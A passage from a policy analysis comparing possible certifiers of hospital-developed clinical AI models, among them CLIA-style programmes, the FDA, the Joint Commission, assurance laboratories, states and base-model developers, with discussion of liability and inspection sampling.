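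A certificate for a *site* covers the institution's staff, procedures and records. A CLIA certificate is mainly a site certificate. Site certificates remain valid when a model is retrained, but a hospital with excellent procedures can still deploy a poor model.

A process certificate covers the way the hospital changes its model. The certifier approves the data, tests and pass marks in advance, and the hospital may then release any version that passes. The FDA's predetermined change control plans do this for commercial products. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend managing laboratory AI as a cycle of validation, monitoring, change control and periodic revalidation. A process certificate would have to cover roughly the same steps.

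Suppose a hospital retrains its discharge summariser every quarter. Over two years, it would need eight certificates if a certifier had to approve each model, but only one if the certifier approved the retraining process. An inspector could check that process by picking two of the eight versions and confirming that each had passed the required tests before anyone used it.

### A programme like CLIA

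In December 2024 two groups proposed regulating clinical AI much as CLIA regulates laboratories. Herman, Reece and Gary Weissman want both the federal government and each hospital involved. As Penn LDI describes their proposal, an accountable person would have a role like the laboratory director's, and the hospital would keep written policies and continually check that its models still work. Riskier and more complex tools would get closer oversight. Companies that host clinical AI would share the responsibility. If the programme also copied CLIA's inspections, CMS, a state agency or an approved private accreditor would carry them out every two years.

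The other group, led by researchers from Utah, Duke and Texas, had published a similar plan about a week earlier. The group found that most of CLIA's principles apply to technologies other than laboratory tests, and it presented the programme as a supplement to central regulation.

Herman, who runs a hospital hormone laboratory, argues that an individual clinician can't be expected to know all the ways an AI tool can fail. This argument applies strongly to the sepsis flag, because the clinicians on the ward never see the cases it misses.

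The main obstacle is legal authority. CLIA covers facilities that examine material from the human body, and in July 2026 CMS and the CDC published a request for information on how far that definition reaches. *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, reviews their questions. The agencies ask what part AI plays in interpreting tissue slides and how laboratories verify software, computers and monitors. They also ask about "data-only" facilities, including some that interpret risk-factor calculations.

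These questions clearly apply to a Ki-67 counter. A sepsis flag that combines blood results with heart rates and nurses' notes is much further from laboratory testing, and a discharge summary is further still. A draft CLIA amendment from the Association for Molecular Pathology would likewise cover AI algorithms only when laboratories use them as part of a testing procedure. A programme for ward models would therefore need a new law or a different source of authority.

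CMS may already have that authority, because it sets the conditions that hospitals must meet to receive Medicare payments. Penn LDI mentions a competing proposal to use CMS's existing rules to require local oversight of AI. Few hospitals could afford to lose those payments, so such a requirement could be as powerful as CLIA without requiring an act of Congress.

Herman and his co-authors acknowledge that it isn't clear who would fund their programme. They also expect suppliers of record systems, among others, to call it too burdensome. Laboratories pay for CLIA through fees, and hospitals could do the same. The inspections themselves need not cost much. Going by the 2025 national survey, about 2,300 of the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals use predictive models that they developed themselves. If each inspection took eight working days, including preparation and the report, visiting all of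 them every two years would take

2,300 ÷ 2 × 8 = 9,200 working days a year

or about 42 full-time inspectors.

The larger cost would be the hospitals' own staff, above all a qualified director. CLIA lets one person direct up to five laboratories, and a similar rule for AI would let five small hospitals share a director. They would not need to share a model, so they could avoid the legal risks of passing one between institutions.

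### What CAP and ADLM want

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) and the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) both think laboratory methods suit AI, but they differ over how much the government should add.

In a February letter to the health department, CAP (2026) describes FDA review and CLIA as complementary. The FDA examines a product before it is sold, and the laboratory then checks that it works locally. CAP accredits more than 8,300 laboratories and requires their directors to ensure that AI is validated before the laboratory uses it on patients. It offers its accreditation and proficiency testing as a template for AI, and argues that laboratories should monitor AI at least as often as conventional tests.

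However, in *CLIA's future is on the table* (2026), a summary of its reply to the July request, CAP urges regulators to keep CLIA's rules technology-neutral and not to expand them. The two positions are consistent if CAP wants other departments to adopt laboratory methods voluntarily.

CAP's advice suits purchased products better than models built in-house. It advises pathologists to start with the FDA-approved label, which an in-house model doesn't have. CAP also wants the health department to repeal the rule against discrimination by decision support tools, arguing that vendors build the tools and know the data behind them. A hospital that fine-tunes a model has chosen some of that data itself, so it can't use that argument to excuse itself.

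ADLM asks for more federal involvement. Its 2026 letter to the health department calls for guidance on validation, a clear division of duties among laboratories, developers and hospitals, and mandatory monitoring. Its policy brief, *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, recommends independent evaluation of locally developed systems as well as commercial ones, but doesn't specify who should do it. The brief also calls for payment policies that cover the cost of oversight. Otherwise, a hospital that spends $80,000 on validation earns no more from its model than one that spends nothing.

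CAP and ADLM both have a stake in the outcome. CAP sells accreditation and proficiency testing, and many of ADLM's members would do the new work. Both organisations also have more practical experience of this kind of oversight than almost anyone else in medicine.

### The FDA

The FDA has the clearest legal power to prevent the use of an unreviewed sepsis flag on patients. It also has the most experience, having authorised more than 950 devices that use AI by late 2024, mostly for radiology. Its reviewers don't work for the hospital or depend on its goodwill.

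The FDA would struggle with the number of applications. It clears roughly 3,000 moderate-risk devices a year, and one application a year from each of 2,300 hospitals would nearly double that workload. The standard fee is modest compared with the cost of validation, but a small hospital would find it hard to gather enough evidence for an application.

Retraining makes the problem worse. The FDA aims to decide on a moderate-risk device within 90 days, not counting the time the applicant takes to answer questions. A hospital that retrained every quarter would have a new version before the FDA had cleared the old one. A change control plan would solve this, but writing one takes expertise. *Evolution of Next-Generation Multiplex Lateral Flow Immunoassays*, a review of rapid tests that includes AI readers, notes that approval of a locked algorithm is still the easiest route to market.

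Herman objects that the FDA doesn't oversee bedside care. It could approve a hospital's monitoring plan, but it is poorly placed to notice that blood results have stopped reaching the model.

### Accreditors

In 2026 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate for the responsible use of AI. Any healthcare organisation may apply, including those it doesn't accredit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate.

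The Joint Commission's certification is for the site. It covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and staff training but does not validate individual tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The Joint Commission worked on the underlying guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies.

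*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI, applies to tools that hospitals develop themselves as well as those they buy. It recommends that hospitals name someone with technical expertise to lead the work, and check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. It also recommends that they report AI-related harm confidentially to an independent organisation, which could then notice the same fault in several hospitals.

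The guidance explicitly does not direct how anyone develops a tool. This limit is reasonable for a hospital that buys its AI, but it leaves a hospital that fine-tunes a model without direction on the choice of training data or the effect of training on safety behaviour. A hospital could satisfy the guidance without testing whether its patient chatbot still recognises an emergency.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) pays closer attention to how individual tools perform. Its ARCH-AI programme, launched in 2024, recognises imaging departments that follow good practice. ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* requires a facility that develops models without FDA clearance to attest to doing so. The facility must also register for Assess-AI, a national registry that compares a site's AI performance with its peers', according to AHRA's *ARCH-AI, Assess-AI Helping Hospital Administrators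 Advance Responsible AI in Medical Imaging*.

An attestation is only the facility's own statement, but a registry suits models that change, because the next batch of data may show whether performance dropped after a new version went live. An inspector might not arrive for another year. ACR is also developing an automated way to assess models that draft radiology reports, which could suit a system like Northwestern's. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program*, ACR expects its governing council to approve a formal accreditation programme in spring 2027.

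Radiology and pathology have specialist bodies that could examine a local model, but the sepsis flag belongs to neither speciality. Accreditors also depend on fees from the organisations they judge. CMS limits this conflict of interest among laboratory accreditors by reinspecting a sample of the laboratories, but no government agency appears to recheck holders of the voluntary AI certificates.

### Assurance laboratories

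At the end of 2023, CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of independent laboratories to test health AI, and later planned about 30. Health officials in the Biden administration promoted the idea. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes how the plan collapsed. In October 2024, when CHAI was promising two working laboratories by the end of the year, about 80 people from its member organisations were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay and how poorer hospitals would benefit.

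In early 2025, CHAI dropped the plan, which its chief executive, Brian Anderson, now calls a mistake. He found that clinicians were less interested in testing tools before purchase than in monitoring them after launch. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals told him that overseeing a handful of models already cost it millions of dollars a year.

Critics had also questioned the laboratories' independence. Reader (2024) reported that CHAI's chair expected major universities to host them. Julie Yoo, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected that several of the proposed reviewers ran their own AI incubators and might judge competitors. The conflict she described was real, although her firm also has an interest because it invests in start-ups. Four Republican members of Congress warned in a letter that the laboratories would lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry controls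 its own regulator (Healthcare IT News, *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*).

The Trump administration then ruled out federal support. In October 2025, Jim O'Neill and Marty Makary, then the deputy health secretary and the FDA commissioner, wrote in *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, published in the Washington Examiner, that no private group would operate as an "implicitly government-backed regulator". They also refused to make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories or any other model the government could not hold accountable. A CLIA-style programme could arguably meet the objection about accountability, because CMS supervises the private accreditors that inspect laboratories and can withdraw their approval.

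Smaller versions of the idea still exist. BeeKeeper AI, one of CHAI's partners, can run different vendors' heart failure algorithms on de-identified records from two medical schools. The American Heart Association is working on a similar service with the company Dandelion Health.

An outside laboratory has difficulty certifying a locally fine-tuned model because its test records come from other hospitals' patients. A model trained on one hospital's notes may do well on that hospital's wards but badly on records from elsewhere. To test it properly, the laboratory would need the hospital's own records, but many hospitals chose a local model to keep those records on the premises. Assurance laboratories are better suited to certifying base models, or a single frozen model that many small hospitals share.

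### States

States license hospitals and regulate medical practice, so a state could require approval of in-house models without deciding whether they are medical devices. New York requires approval of in-house laboratory tests, but it has a state laboratory whose scientists review the applications, and few other states could provide that expertise.

New York's permit requirement also applies to laboratories outside the state, but a hospital uses its own model only on its own patients, so a strict programme in one state would do little for patients in another. Most states seem to have other priorities. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*, the health AI laws that states enacted in the second quarter of 2026 mainly concerned chatbots, insurers' and providers' use of AI, and disclosure to users.

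### The hospital itself

The hospital has the records, the staff who use the model and the ability to test a new version the same week. No outside certifier can match this, so the hospital will have to approve each version even if someone else also certifies it. But the hospital also wants the project to succeed, and *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* gives little reason to assume it will look hard for failures.

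A hospital's approval of its own model is more credible if someone other than the builder decides whether to release the model. If the hospital has only one AI engineer, a reviewer from a neighbouring hospital could visit and read a random sample of outputs. Laboratory directors also approve their own laboratories' tests, but they risk a two-year ban, and nobody risks a comparable penalty for a bad model used on the wards.

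### What can the developer of the base model certify?

A developer can vouch for the file it released by publishing the model's test scores, describing its training data and warning users about any faults found. Once a hospital changes the parameters, it has a different model from the one the developer tested. Even if the developer tested a standard fine-tuning recipe, it could promise only typical results, because safety behaviour varies between training runs.

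Google has shown no interest in certifying locally modified models. Mohta and Golden present MedGemma 2 as a model developers can use to build clinical tools, but a hospital bound by the "as is" terms of the earlier MedGemma models can't rely on Google to certify its version.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to those who build systems on them. Annex XII lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture, its input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. This information would help a hospital fill in its own technical file, but the list doesn't include performance on medical tasks.

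The Act also exempts many free and open-source models from this duty if the developer publishes their parameters and information about their architecture and use. A licence that restricts use may disqualify a model. A hospital should therefore check what documentation exists before it chooses a base model.

### Who is liable when the model causes harm?

American law has not settled who is liable when a hospital's own model harms a patient. Under ordinary negligence law, the patient could probably sue both the physician who relied on the model and the hospital that built it. CAP wants developers to share liability with physicians because developers know how their tools work. A hospital that fine-tunes a model is one of its developers, so sharing liability might protect the physician without reducing what the hospital owes.

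A claim against the developer of the base model would be harder. A patient who never accepted the licence isn't bound by it and could sue Google, but under the earlier MedGemma terms the hospital might then have to cover Google's costs. Testing the model before and after retraining would help show where a dangerous mistake came from. If the base model also makes the mistake, it was there before the hospital retrained the model; otherwise, the hospital probably introduced it.

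Voluntary standards can also matter in court. The *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence* covers local acceptance testing and has a section on AI that the FDA doesn't regulate. It cites a 2003 Arizona case in which a concurring judge wrote that specialists' published standards are useful in deciding what care a doctor owed, even though they don't set the legal standard. A patient's lawyer could therefore ask why a hospital skipped a test that professional societies recommend. A certificate would give the hospital some evidence of care, but it wouldn't be a complete defence.

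Retraining a model could make a European hospital liable as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products that are placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, as the manufacturer. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A public hospital's liability may depend on whether its care is a commercial activity.

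### Comparing the certifiers

| Certifier | Legal power over the model | Main cost to the hospital | Independence | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIA-style programme | None yet outside laboratories | A director's time, and fees | Good, if the government checks the inspectors | The director approves the new version and inspectors review it later |
| FDA | Strong for the sepsis flag, doubtful for summaries | Evidence for the application | High | New review, unless a change plan covers it |
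| Accreditor | None, because certification is voluntary | Fees and staff time | Moderate, because hospitals pay and can choose | The site's certificate continues |
| Assurance laboratory | None | A fee for each test | Depends on the host and who pays | New test |
| State | Potentially strong | Depends on the law | High | Depends on the law |
| Hospital | Controls its own use | Validation | Low | Can test at once |
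| Base-model developer | Only through its licence | Little | Low | Cannot vouch for the new parameters |

Three arrangements look most plausible. The first is FDA review with a change control plan. The second is a CLIA-style programme that CMS makes a condition of Medicare payment, combined with New York's practice of reviewing high-risk tools before use. In the third, which is already available, the hospital approves its own models and can seek a voluntary Joint Commission certificate.

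### The 150-bed hospital under three schemes

If the FDA had to review its sepsis flag, the hospital would probably abandon it. The hospital has about 300 past cases for both training and testing, and a company with data from dozens of hospitals could submit a far better application to the FDA. The hospital would then buy a cleared product and check it locally. Patients might well be better off, unless the commercial tools handle the hospital's notes badly.

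Under a CLIA-style programme, the hospital might be able to use the flag, but only after outside approval, because the method is new to the hospital and a missed case can be fatal. The reviewers could approve a retraining process at the same time, but the small number of cases would limit how reliably that process could screen new versions. Suppose each new version must catch at least 53 of 60 fresh cases, or 88%. A version with a true sensitivity of only 80% would pass about 7% of the time, and a good one with 90% sensitivity would fail about 25% of the time. The reviewers might reasonably allow retraining only once the hospital could pool test cases with its neighbours.

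With a Joint Commission certificate, the hospital could start using the flag as soon as its own committee agreed. The Joint Commission would look at how the hospital monitors its tools, but its certificate would not show that the flag catches enough cases. The flag needs more outside scrutiny than that, because nobody on the ward can see when it fails.

The model that drafts discharge summaries needs less scrutiny. The FDA would probably never review it if it gave no treatment advice of its own. In a CLIA-style programme, the director would approve the model after physicians had reviewed 300 summaries. An inspector could later compare 30 recent drafts with the patients' charts. If 5% of drafts contained a serious error, the inspector would have a 79% chance of finding at least one, but at an error rate of 1% the chance would be only 26%. A brief inspection would therefore probably detect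 a bad system, but finding no errors would not show that the system was good.

The Joint Commission certificate may be enough for the summaries if the hospital also reviews a fresh sample after each retraining, because a physician still reads and signs every draft. The schemes would differ again if the hospital used the same model for a chatbot on its patient website. The FDA could treat a chatbot that gives patients medical advice as a device. A CLIA-style programme would require the director to validate the model again for the new use, and would require outside approval before the model gave high-risk advice. The Joint Commission certificate would not require outside approval before patients began using the chatbot.
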